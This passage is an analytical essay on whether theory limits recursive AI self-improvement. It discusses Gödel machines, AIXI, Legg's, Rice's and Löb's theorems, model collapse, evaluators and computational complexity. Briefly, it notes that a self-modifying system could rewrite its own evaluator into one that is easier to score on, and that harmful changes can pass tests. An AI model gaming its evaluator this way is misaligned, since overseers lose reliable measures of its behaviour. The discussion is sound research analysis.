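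Schmidhuber's best reply is that some useful proofs may be short. If a rewrite makes a subroutine twice as fast and takes hardly any time to carry out, the machine may easily prove that it is an improvement without calculating its exact utility. This is plausible for simple changes to code, but it is a long way from designing a more intelligent system. He also suggests adding useful theorems to the axioms at the start, so that the machine won't have to prove them. He wrote that the remaining practical question was which theorems to add.

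A bigger difficulty is that most improvements in AI don't come with proofs. Researchers adopt a new training method because it worked in experiments, and it is hard to see how they could derive its expected benefit from axioms about computer hardware and the world. People make unproven improvements all the time, so Schmidhuber seems wrong to argue that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either". His own earlier self-modifying learners also made unproven improvements, keeping a change if the measured rewards came in faster afterwards and undoing it otherwise.

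Michael Zhang, a PhD student at Toronto, objects in an informal note that assuming a capable proof searcher "almost feels like cheating". He argues that if a Gödel machine could deliver general AI, building one must be at least as hard as building general AI, and that the difficulty lies in the proof searcher. This is correct for a Gödel machine that works in a reasonable time, but a hopelessly slow one would be much easier to write.

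Members of Schmidhuber's own group tried to build a Gödel machine. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber presented work on the problem in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011) and *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation* (2012). In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Steunebrink described the construction as "currently ongoing work", ten years after Schmidhuber first published the design. He was still optimistic. Programmers had once used self-modifying code to save memory, but mostly gave it up because it caused too many errors. Steunebrink thought automated reasoning had become mature enough for a machine to decide on its own modifications.

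### Can anything cheaper stand in for these designs?

Real computers approximate universal Turing machines with little overhead, but the designs here multiply the running time by something like 2^l, or add a term of that size. As written, they are impractical in a way that universal computation is not, and this supports the sceptical comparison much better than the lack of an endless tape does.

A defender can reply that these are limits to approach from below, not systems anyone should expect to build as written. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-authored by Hutter, takes this view of AIXI, treating it as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. The report compares the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately provide a recipe for a modern engine. Algorithms that approximate AIXI exist and improve with more compute,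 but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing compute for only linear gains.

Genewein and colleagues also suggest that today's language models may already approximate part of the ideal with much less computation. AIXI relies on a universal predictor, and training a large model to predict internet text can be seen as a limited form of universal prediction. They admit that their arguments are neither complete nor conclusive, and that modern AI has not developed mainly from this theory.

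Even if they are right, this supports superhuman AI more than self-improving AI. AIXI never changes its own program, so people could approximate it more closely by designing larger training runs.

Testing whether a rewrite is useful takes far less computation than searching for a proof, as the Gödel machine does. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), practical self-improving systems all rely on testing instead of proof. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, uses external benchmarks to judge its changes. However, a harmful change can pass a test, and Schmidhuber's theorem doesn't apply to systems that skip the proof, so their achievements have to be judged on their own evidence.

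Sceptics correctly reply that these theorems don't imply the existence of an approximation that needs little compute. Hutter himself expected that removing the factor 2^l without giving up universality would "almost certainly be a very difficult task".

Not every self-improving system has to be slowed by this factor. Levin search is so slow because it starts with no information about which programs are promising. Its running time is about t/P, where t is the time the solution takes to run and P is the share of search time given to the solution. For a 100-bit program in a blind search, P is 1/2^100. If a system could propose the right program once in every 10,000 attempts, and each attempt took one second, it would need about three hours.

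Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about chess, where giving brute-force search more compute also fails and progress comes from searching more efficiently. The optimality theorems don't explain where good guesses come from. In Solomonoff's scheme they come from problems the system has already solved, and in today's language models they come largely from text and code that people wrote.

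## Do logic and computability theory forbid self-improvement?

Levin search, AIXI-tl and the Gödel machine are impractical because they need far too much time. Some sceptics go further and claim that theorems of logic and computability rule out self-improvement, or cap it at a low level, however much time and memory a machine has. If that were true, substantial self-improvement would be impossible even in theory, unlike a universal Turing machine.

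Most of these theorems are beyond dispute, but we need to check whether they apply to systems that anyone would build, and whether they would also rule out things people already do. Human researchers can't prove unprovable statements either, yet they have been improving AI since the 1950s.

### Powerful predictors can't be simple

The online commenter who doubted self-optimising AI relied on a result by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2018, first circulated in 2006), Legg considered programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. By his definition, a program can "learn to predict" a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes and even if nobody can tell when it has stopped.

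One example is a gigabyte of random data repeated forever. Any program that prints this sequence must contain the whole gigabyte, but a very short program can learn to predict it by memorising the first gigabyte and then repeating it. The short program makes about four billion mistakes during the first gigabyte and none after that. Another participant in the exchange objected that the predictor takes up a gigabyte once it has memorised the data. But Legg counts only the program's length at the start, which makes sense if the question is how much its designers have to put in.

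Legg measures a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints it. He first shows that every predictor fails on some sequence. If each symbol in a sequence is the opposite of the predictor's guess, the predictor gets every symbol wrong. A program that prints this sequence only has to run the predictor and flip its guesses, so it is barely longer than the predictor. A short predictor therefore fails on a sequence of low complexity. Predictors that can learn every sequence up to a complexity of n bits do exist, but they must be roughly n bits long themselves.

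He then shows that when n is large, nobody can prove that any particular program is one of them. Suppose a short program searches all possible proofs for one showing that some predictor can learn every sequence up to a complexity of a million bits, and prints the first such predictor it finds. Only a program of about a million bits could produce such a predictor, so the short program can't, and if the axioms are consistent there is no such proof to find. Legg estimates that this limit begins at around n = 1,000, which is only 125 characters of text.

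Legg concluded that "mathematical analysis cannot be used to discover these algorithms". He also draws a less drastic lesson in the same paper, that developing very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". That fairly describes how people build language models, and a self-improving system could experiment too. His theorem counts against systems like the Gödel machine, which change themselves only when they have a proof that the change is useful.

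The theorem also requires a predictor to learn every sequence up to the given complexity. Legg proves that a single short program can learn every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. For the 300th symbol, that allows about 10^90 steps, more than any computer will ever take. So in practice, nobody could generate the sequences that require a complex predictor. The short program is useless too, because it works by brute-force search. A superhuman AI only has to predict things that actually happen, and do it better than people. It has to do so in a reasonable time, and Legg's theorems don't cover how hard that is, because they give the predictor unlimited time and data.

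### Rice's theorem

A self-improving system has to find out whether its redesigned code is better. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine from a program's text whether the program has a given kind of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. Yampolskiy applies the theorem to the behaviour of "being very intelligent" and lists it among the obstacles to recursive self-improvement.

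The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a program could perfectly detect which programs play good chess. To find out whether a program P ever stops, we could write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then plays good chess. The new program plays good chess only if P stops, so the detector would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

This argument holds only if the detector must work on every program, including ones built to defeat it. Engineers can instead reject programs they can't check. Programmers of safety-critical software do this, and they often give each loop a fixed maximum number of repetitions to make their code easier to check. Yampolskiy concedes that programs designed with a specific goal in mind avoid the problem.

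In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) applies similar reasoning to general intelligence. He argues that no computable procedure, including one the AI runs on itself, can certify general intelligence both soundly (never approving a system that doesn't qualify) and completely (never missing one that does). He concludes that self-improvement schemes are ill-posed if they rely on a system certifying its own generality.

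That seems right, but improvement doesn't require such a certificate. A system can discard many good candidates and still make progress, as long as the ones it keeps are usually better. It can also measure its performance instead of proving that it has improved. If two versions each attempt 1,000 tasks drawn at random from a large collection, each version's measured success rate will be within about three percentage points of its true rate 95% of the time. Majumdar more usefully warns that a small change in the mix of tasks can turn success into failure, so the measurement applies only to tasks like those in the collection, a limit that exams for people share.

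### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Some researchers want an AI to prove that its successor is safe before building it, so that its goals survive many rounds of self-modification. In a 2013 draft, announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff modeled agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

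Suppose that a parent AI acts only when it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe, and that it is thinking of building a child that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't check the child's future actions one by one, because it doesn't know what situations the child will face. It has to reason in general terms:

1. The child will act only if it has a proof that the action is safe.
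2. If there is a proof that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. So everything the child does will be safe.

The parent can't prove the second step, even though it looks harmless. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove "if I can prove S, then S is true" only when it can already prove S itself. For example, let S be "0 = 1". If the parent could prove "if I can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 is true", it could combine this with the fact that 0 isn't 1 and conclude that no proof of 0 = 1 exists. It would then have proved its own consistency, and Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can do that. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls the resulting failure of trust the Löbian obstacle.

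A parent can still trust a child whose axioms are slightly weaker than its own. If the parent has an extra axiom stating that its remaining axioms prove only truths, it can approve a child that uses only the remaining ones. But the child must then build an even weaker grandchild, and the extra axioms eventually run out. This may not matter much, because designers could start with a hundred extra axioms and get a hundred generations, which is as many as Chalmers thought a finite intelligence explosion might need. These axioms are also very abstract, and losing them seems unlikely to make a system worse at engineering.

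Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its successor, not how capable the successor can be. A reckless AI could build a much more capable successor without proving anything about it. Similarly, professors train students who surpass them, without first proving that everything the students conclude will be true.

A defender of proofs can reply that small risks accumulate. Yampolskiy worries that harmless-looking bugs will build up over generations until the software fails or misjudges its own successors. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of introducing a serious unnoticed error, the chance of avoiding such errors is about 90% over ten rewrites but only 37% over a hundred. This is a good reason to want very reliable checks, especially for an AI's goals. It doesn't show that improvement is impossible, because later checks can also catch earlier mistakes.

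There may also be a way round the obstacle. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't prove that such agents would trust their successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch some first results for agents that maximise expected utility. They assume that the world is "fair", meaning that outcomes depend on what an agent does and not on how it thinks. Under this assumption, an agent that chooses its entire plan at once never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, because it could behave as the rewritten agent would.

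A more realistic agent makes its decisions one at a time, which can lead to poor results. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and a mixture earns nothing. If the agent expects to press red the other time, it will press red now, and it would have done better to rewrite itself as an agent that plans both presses together. Demski and colleagues assume that such cases don't arise, and they admit that they rely too heavily on this assumption.

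Their fairness assumption also removes the main reason for an AI to improve itself. Better software finds good actions sooner and with less memory, but this brings no benefit if rewards depend only on the actions. The theorems are about whether an agent's goals and decision rules would last, and have little bearing on whether its abilities could grow.

### A program that rewrites itself is still a program

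*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves that a program can't get beyond the limits of computability by rewriting itself. A fixed universal program can simulate the self-rewriting program, including the steps that alter its code. If the self-rewriting program eventually answers every case of a yes-or-no problem correctly, the fixed program can too, so the problem was already computable. This holds even if the program replaces its own evaluator or the procedure it uses to find improvements. Self-improvement therefore can't produce a general solution to the halting problem.

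The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann reached a more pessimistic conclusion by a similar argument. As Yampolskiy summarises it, Wiedermann ranks cognitive systems on an infinite hierarchy of increasingly hard problems and puts human-level intelligence no higher than the second level. (Problems at that level have the form "is there some x for which a checkable condition holds for every y?", and no program can solve all of them.) On this view, a human-level AI is unlikely to reach a higher level. But Wiedermann also expects future machines to solve the same problems as humans much faster and more reliably, and most people would call such machines superhuman.

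Lu says his theorem puts no upper limit on practical improvement. His example is a system that spends its spare time working out answers and storing them in a table. The range of questions it can answer instantly keeps growing, though it never computes anything that was uncomputable before.

Yampolskiy also offers an attempted proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. It starts with a program that can't solve some problem. If the program could rewrite itself and then solve the problem, it could already solve the problem, with the rewriting as one of the steps. This contradicts the starting assumption, so the program can never produce a rewrite that solves the problem.

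The proof works only if "can't solve" means "can't ever solve, whatever it does first", and in that case it repeats Lu's theorem. By improvement, people usually mean that a system becomes able to solve a problem it can't solve yet, or can't solve in the time available. A woman who doesn't know French may be able to read Proust in French after three years of lessons, and we would call that a new ability. Similarly, a program that needs a century to solve a problem might spend a day rewriting itself and then solve it in an hour.

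Yampolskiy adds that a system may be too complex to understand itself, as a squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain, and that a complete simulation of itself would use up all its memory. But improving a system doesn't require a complete simulation of it. Programmers routinely speed up one part of a large system that none of them understands as a whole.

Nobody has shown that a person can reliably solve an uncomputable problem. If human insight could go beyond what any program can compute, these theorems would limit AI without limiting us, but Lu notes that his results don't support that idea.

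### Problems with no fastest program

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, which seems at first to favour endless self-improvement. For every program that solves such a problem, another is faster on all but finitely many inputs, and the margin can be as large as one likes. For example, Blum's construction gives a problem where, for any program that takes t steps, there is another that takes only about log t. If the first takes 2^1000 steps on a large input, the second takes about 1,000. The same is true of the second program, and so on forever.

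A self-improving program that worked on one of these problems would therefore never run out of possible improvements, but it might never find them. Blum showed in 1971 that no general procedure can turn a program for a problem into one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs. The exceptions could also include every input anyone will ever use, as with galactic algorithms. Blum constructed these problems specially for the proof, so we can infer little from the theorem about the problems people want to solve.

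Blum's theorem is therefore weak evidence for either side. It shows that some problems have no best possible program for improvements to converge on. It also rules out a universal method for speeding up software, but human programmers have made software much faster without one.

### How much can a program gain by itself?

Yampolskiy reports an argument by Matt Mahoney that a program gains little information by rewriting itself. Suppose a program writes an improved successor, which writes another, and so on, with no outside input. The original program and the number n are enough to specify the program after n rewrites, because anyone could run the original and count the rewrites. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits. After a million rewrites, the shortest description of the latest program is therefore at most about 20 bits longer than that of the original, apart from some small overheads.

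Yampolskiy takes this to mean that very little knowledge gain is possible in practice. The limit looks even worse when combined with Legg's theorem. If a program starts with a complexity of 1,000 bits, and Legg's theorem requires a million bits for some very general predictor, the program would need around 2^999,000 rewrites to reach that complexity.

But the length of the shortest description is a poor measure of ability. A program that plays perfect chess can be very short, since it only needs the rules and an instruction to examine every possible continuation, though in practice it would never finish its first move. A superhuman chess program that learned entirely by playing against itself also has a short description, consisting of the rules, the learning method, the number of games to play and the starting value for any random choices. Mahoney's bound allows both programs, because running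 time doesn't count toward description length. Conversely, a program could add a million bits to its complexity by storing a million coin flips, without becoming more intelligent.

In his longer paper, Yampolskiy says the fundamental open problem is whether a system can intentionally invent "a more capable and so a more complex system". The chess example suggests that he is wrong to infer greater complexity from greater capability, at least if complexity means description length.

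### Models trained on their own output

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make a more practical argument about information in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They show that a language model can't generate the training data for a better model, however much text it writes, if the new model only learns to imitate the old one.

With unlimited data, the best possible imitator of a model is an exact copy. If the old model finishes some sentence with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, the new model will score best in training by doing the same, whichever answer is right.

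Limited data makes the problem worse. Suppose each generation draws N samples from the previous one and then reproduces exactly the proportions it saw. Rare outcomes sometimes fail to appear in the samples, and then they never come back. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the chance that two random draws will differ, and each generation loses on average 1/N of it. With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the original diversity is left after 100 generations, and less than 1% after 500. With a million samples per generation, the loss after 100 generations is only about 0.01%. The paper makes clear that this is a simplified model of sampling, not of a neural network.

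Real models can deteriorate in a similar way, which researchers call model collapse. *Learning by Surprise* (2024) describes an experiment that trained Llama2-7B, a small model from Meta, on its own text in each of ten rounds. By the fifth round, the model's writing had become more repetitive and less specific, and by the tenth it tended to repeat phrases and produce meaningless text. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), even a system that perfectly understood its own design would deteriorate this way, because the problem is in the data.

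Outside data can prevent the deterioration, and surprisingly little of it may be enough. In another of Zenil and colleagues' calculations, each new model is a mixture of the old model and the true distribution. If the true distribution's share is a half in the first generation, then a third, a quarter, and so on, the share shrinks towards zero but the original error still disappears completely. If the share shrinks faster, as a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half the original error remains forever. What matters is whether the shares add up to an unlimited total. (With limited samples, the number of samples also has to grow fast enough.)

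Zenil and colleagues make a much narrower argument than their paper's subtitle suggests. The subtitle says that self-improvement and the singularity "are not near without symbolic model synthesis", which sounds like a prediction about language models in general. They describe their thesis as narrower than a universal impossibility theorem, and they withdraw an earlier claim that the share of outside data must never fall towards zero. By symbolic model synthesis they mean building explicit things such as programs, equations or causal models and testing them, and a neural network that does this counts. They say that some leading AI systems, including two they call Fable and Astra, already incorporate it. So their argument rules out a way of training that few laboratories would rely on by itself.

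### Where the limits still matter

These arguments leave one serious restriction: a system can't learn facts about the world just by thinking. This is the data-processing inequality in information theory, which holds that processing data can't add information about an outside subject.

Even so, a system can get a lot more out of the data it has. Zenil and colleagues give the example of a list with a single 1 hidden among zeros. If the list has a million places, the position of the 1 amounts to about 20 bits of information, all of it in the list from the start. A program with time to inspect half of the list gains about 10 bits on average, and a faster program gains more from the same list. Mathematics is mostly like this, since the axioms already determine the theorems and the difficulty is in finding them. A self-improving AI could therefore make a lot of progress in mathematics and programming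 without new data.

In other cases, the data don't contain the missing fact. Lu imagines a person who has privately chosen one of two goals, and nothing the system can observe depends on the choice. However intelligent the system is, it can't work out the goal, though one truthful message would be enough to reveal it. Similarly, if all existing evidence fits two theories of a disease equally well, even a superhuman AI would need a new experiment to choose between them.

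The evaluator causes more trouble, because a test can be misleading even when all its answers are correct. In one of Lu's examples, a learner tries to discover a hidden rule by asking a teacher about particular numbers from 0 to 7. Each number can be written as a sum of 1, 2 and 4, using each at most once. The correct answer is "yes" if the sum uses either 1 or 2 but not both, and "no" otherwise. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, and the teacher answers no, yes and yes. These answers also fit a different rule, "yes if the sum uses 4", which gives the wrong answer for 1. If the learner knows in advance that the rule depends only on whether the sum uses an odd or even number of parts from some fixed selection of 1, 2 and 4, it can identify the rule by asking about 1, 2 and 4 instead.

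Lu also simulated larger versions of this task, with strings of 8, 12 or 16 bits. In one set of 600 trials, nine-tenths of the examples came from one quarter of the possible strings, and the learner had to decide when it could manage without the teacher.

| The learner stops when | Trials in which it stopped | Trials in which it stopped with an error rate above 2% | Average answers used |
|---|---|---|---|
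| its own predictions stop changing | 99.8% | 32.2% | 27 |
| it makes no mistakes on 252 fresh questions | 88% | 0% | 1,033 |
| it has asked a set of questions known to settle the rule | 100% | 0% | 12 |

The learners that relied on their own consistency stopped too early in almost a third of the trials. Checking against fresh answers avoided this but used nearly 40 times as many answers. These are toy problems, and the exact numbers won't carry over to language models, but Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their survey of self-improvement research. They rank evaluators by reliability, from formal proof checkers down to a model's opinion of its own work, and report that the strongest demonstrated improvements come from systems with evaluators near the top. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that choosing the best training data also depends on a reliable signal,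 which systems working on their own often lack.

The evaluator does not have to be human. A chess program can generate all of its own training games because the rules determine who won, and a proof checker can reject an invalid proof however confident the model was. The evaluator also does not have to be more intelligent than the system it evaluates, since the rules of chess are no harder to apply to a superhuman player than to a beginner.

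The hard case is improvement across nearly all domains, where no fixed score captures what "better" means. Yampolskiy asks how a system should compare a version of itself that is better at chess with one that is better at poker, and who should judge the top-level parts that judge everything else. A system free to rewrite its own evaluator may end up with one that is merely easier to score well on. Zenil and colleagues regard this as the main difficulty for broad recursive self-improvement. It is a difficult engineering problem that human institutions also face, but no theorem shows that it is insoluble.

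Zenil and colleagues also distinguish a system that works without people from one that is cut off from the world. An AI that ran its own laboratory could work without human help and still get new facts from its instruments, and none of these theorems would rule out its self-improvement. The experiments would still take money and time.

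## How far can better software go on finite memory and time?

A system that rewrites its own software on fixed hardware can only make better use of the memory and computing speed it already has. Estimates of how much improvement this allows differ by several orders of magnitude, but most are large.

### Physics and the brain

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI chip, draws about 1,000 watts and performs up to 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit arithmetic operations per second, so each operation uses about 4.4 × 10^-13 joules, or 150 million times Landauer's bound for erasing one bit.

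This overstates the room for improvement, because one arithmetic operation involves many bit operations. If each arithmetic operation erases a thousand bits, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 150,000. Ordinary transistors probably can't close even that gap, since Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that conventional chips could become only about 200 times more efficient than those of the time. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could in principle go below Landauer's bound, but nobody has built a competitive one. A program can't lower the energy its chip uses per operation by rewriting itself, so it would have to design a better chip and get a factory to make it.

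The brain is a more relevant comparison for software. It runs on about 20 watts, a fiftieth of what the B200 draws, so human-level ability evidently fits in modest hardware. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much arithmetic it would take to match the brain. Between 10^13 and 10^15 signals reach the brain's synapses every second. If imitating the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10%.

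A single B200 has enough processing power by the middle estimate, but it would take about 45 of them to reach the top of the 10^13 to 10^17 range. The range is wide because nobody knows which biological details matter for intelligence. Carlsmith assumed that somebody had the right software, which he said might be very hard to create.

We can make a similar comparison for learning. A brain doing 10^15 operations per second would do about 6 × 10^23 in its first twenty years (about 6 × 10^8 seconds). The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or some 800 times as many. With Carlsmith's range, the ratio could be anywhere from 8 to 80,000. The comparison is unfair in both directions, since evolution shaped the brain before it learned anything and no person has read as much as Grok 4. Still, it is some evidence that training software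 could become much more efficient.

### What a 1,000-fold gain buys

More efficient software helps much more with some problems than with others. Suppose a system can solve problems up to size 100 in the time it has, and then becomes 1,000 times more efficient.

| Steps needed for a problem of size n | Largest size before | Largest size after |
|---|---|---|
| n | 100 | 100,000 |
| n² | 100 | about 3,200 |
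| n³ | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2^n | 100 | 110 |

The linear problem grows 1,000-fold and the quadratic one about 32-fold, but the exponential one grows by only 10 units, because 2^10 is 1,024. Many problems in scheduling, routing and chip design are NP-hard, and every known method for solving them exactly takes roughly exponential time in the worst case.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, and Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, have both used this kind of fact to argue that AI will be less powerful than people fear. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, fills in the steps of the argument:

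1. Most tasks an intelligent agent faces are hard in this sense.
2. Nobody can solve hard problems except at small sizes.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger problems than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

Naam also applied the idea to self-improvement. He wrote that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern objects that the AI could produce an equally intelligent successor by copying itself.

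The figure doesn't fit Naam's own premises either. A team at level 1 has built an AI at level 2. Under a square law, a designer with twice the ability can reach a level √2 times as high, so the AI's successor should be at about 2.8. The next two generations reach 3.4 and 3.7, and the series levels off at 4. With exponential difficulty, the worst case Naam considered, it levels off just above 3. Neither series grows without limit, as Naam says, but both end at three or four times the ability of an entire research team.

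The limit depends on the first step, though. If the team could build an AI only 10% more intelligent than itself, the series would stop at 21% above the team's intelligence under the square law.

### Getting around hard problems

The proofs of hardness concern exact answers to the worst cases, and people rarely need either. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units in March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be more than 69 units shorter, which is less than a hundredth of one percent. Proving that Helsgaun's route was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor. Gwern reports a route within 0.0474% of the best possible for a much larger tour of 1,904,711 cities.

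Approximation doesn't always work this well. One common problem is to cover a list of requirements with as few items as possible. A simple method from the 1970s repeatedly picks the item that covers the most remaining requirements. No fast algorithm can guarantee a much better result unless P = NP (unless every problem with quickly checkable answers is also quick to solve). But this limit, too, concerns worst cases.

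An agent can also change the problem into an easier one. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor for it to read.

Gwern replies to the fourth and fifth steps that small advantages often decide contests. Magnus Carlsen's chess rating peaked at about 2,882, and the program Komodo was rated 3,358 in 2016. By the standard rating formula, Komodo would score about 94% against him in single games and, ignoring draws, win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Chess and Go, which Myhrvold mentioned as AI's most impressive successes, are computationally hard, but programs became superhuman at both without solving either.

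This reply is strong where there is an opponent, but weaker in science, where a chemist who can simulate 110 particles exactly instead of 100 has no opponent to beat. But complexity theory limits human chemists in the same way, so it gives no reason to expect AI to stop at the human level. Genewein and colleagues also accept that complexity theory limits any superintelligence, but think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence.

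### New claims about the limits of algorithms

Some sceptics rely on more specific conjectures about how fast software can ever become. One of these may now be false, and AI systems found the evidence against it. In the 3-SAT problem, a computer must decide whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. The exponential time hypothesis holds that this takes at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that refutes it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

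2^O(n log log n / √log n).

For large enough n, this is faster than 2^(εn) for every positive ε, but only slightly. Older methods solve 3-SAT in about 1.31^n steps. If the constant hidden in the O is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the new algorithm is faster than these only above about 10^160 variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. With a constant of one half, the crossover would still be around 10^16 variables. Brunner and colleagues also show that many hardness results still hold, with slightly weaker exponents, if an older conjecture called the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true. The new algorithms don't contradict that conjecture.

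The refutation still needs checking. *Precedence Constraint Scheduling on a Fixed Number of Machines* (November 2026) notes that the most far-reaching of these recent claims had not yet received comprehensive independent verification. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, the hypothesis's two originators were helping to organise a review, as was Ryan Williams, an MIT researcher who had long doubted the hypothesis. Williams called the refutation "still a theoretical result", but thought it opened the possibility of much more efficient computing.

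Matrix multiplication matters more directly, since today's AI models spend most of their computation on it. In November OpenAI claimed a proof that the best possible method for multiplying n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations. Many experts had expected the exponent to be 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) was even more surprised that AI could prove any lower limit above 2. He had not expected that to be much easier than settling whether P equals NP.

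*OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's claim that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least half of n^2.25 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. OpenAI published a version of the proof that a computer can check, but it covers a narrower claim about methods without division. No independent expert review had been announced.

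For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes 10^12 multiplications and the claimed minimum is 5 × 10^8. If the proof holds, no exact method can cut the schoolbook number by more than a factor of about 2,000. This wouldn't limit AI software to a 2,000-fold gain, because a model can use approximate numbers, skip most of its weights for each token, or multiply fewer matrices. The result also doesn't provide a method that is faster on real chips.

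Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports another OpenAI claim, about the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. The new method would reduce the work from n log n steps to about n √log n. For a million data points, that reduces the work by a factor of about 4.5, though constant factors could easily cancel the gain. Engineers have relied on the old method for about sixty years, so even a mature algorithm can apparently still be improved, at least in theory.

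### Limits of prediction

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence has argued that intelligence is limited because the future is unpredictable. Small errors grow as a forecast extends further ahead, and eventually more computation doesn't help. Suppose that errors in a weather model double every two days. Measurements twice as accurate then give two more days of useful forecasts, and measurements 1,000 times as accurate give only about 20 more, as in the exponential row of the table.

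Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that these limits exist but doubts that humans are close to them. He relies on a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile launch. The best of them, called superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. At least some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on forecasting, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others. People's mental simulations typically involve about three causes and six steps, whereas computer models can include thousands of variables.

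This is good evidence that some people are well short of the limit, but it only covers questions that resolve fairly soon. In Tetlock's earlier study of long-term political forecasts, experts did no better than people who simply read newspapers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein attributed this to the task being impossible rather than to the experts being bad at it. Sotala replies that a field's predictability depends partly on the forecaster. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory and better instruments.

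He is probably right about fields where there are patterns to find and quick feedback on mistakes, such as programming, where a system can run a modified program and see what happens. Predicting how a society will react to a new technology ten years later is not such a field, and a superhuman AI might be only slightly better at it than we are.

### How fast software has improved

Researchers measure software progress by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same score. Genewein and colleagues collect several estimates. The compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, has fallen about 3-fold per year, and results for language models are similar. Ho and colleagues combined many benchmarks in 2025 and estimated about 6-fold per year. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen faster, by 5- to 10-fold per year in one analysis and 13-fold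 in another.

These figures measure different things. The lower ones mostly cover the network's design and main training run, while broader ones can also include better data and later training. Prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between companies. If developers train their models for the kind of question on a benchmark, the score can improve faster than general ability. Over ten years, a 3-fold gain each year multiplies to about 59,000-fold, while a 6-fold gain each year multiplies to about 60 million-fold.

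A system confined to fixed hardware faces a more serious problem. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from small models and measured how much efficiency was lost. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain, and they estimated from other papers that the ones they hadn't tested added less than another 10-fold. That left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

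They then compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. As an invented example, suppose the old design needs C^1.2 operations to match what the new one does with C. The new design is then 10 times more efficient when C is 10^5, and 10,000 times more efficient when C is 10^20. By extrapolating from their experiments, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

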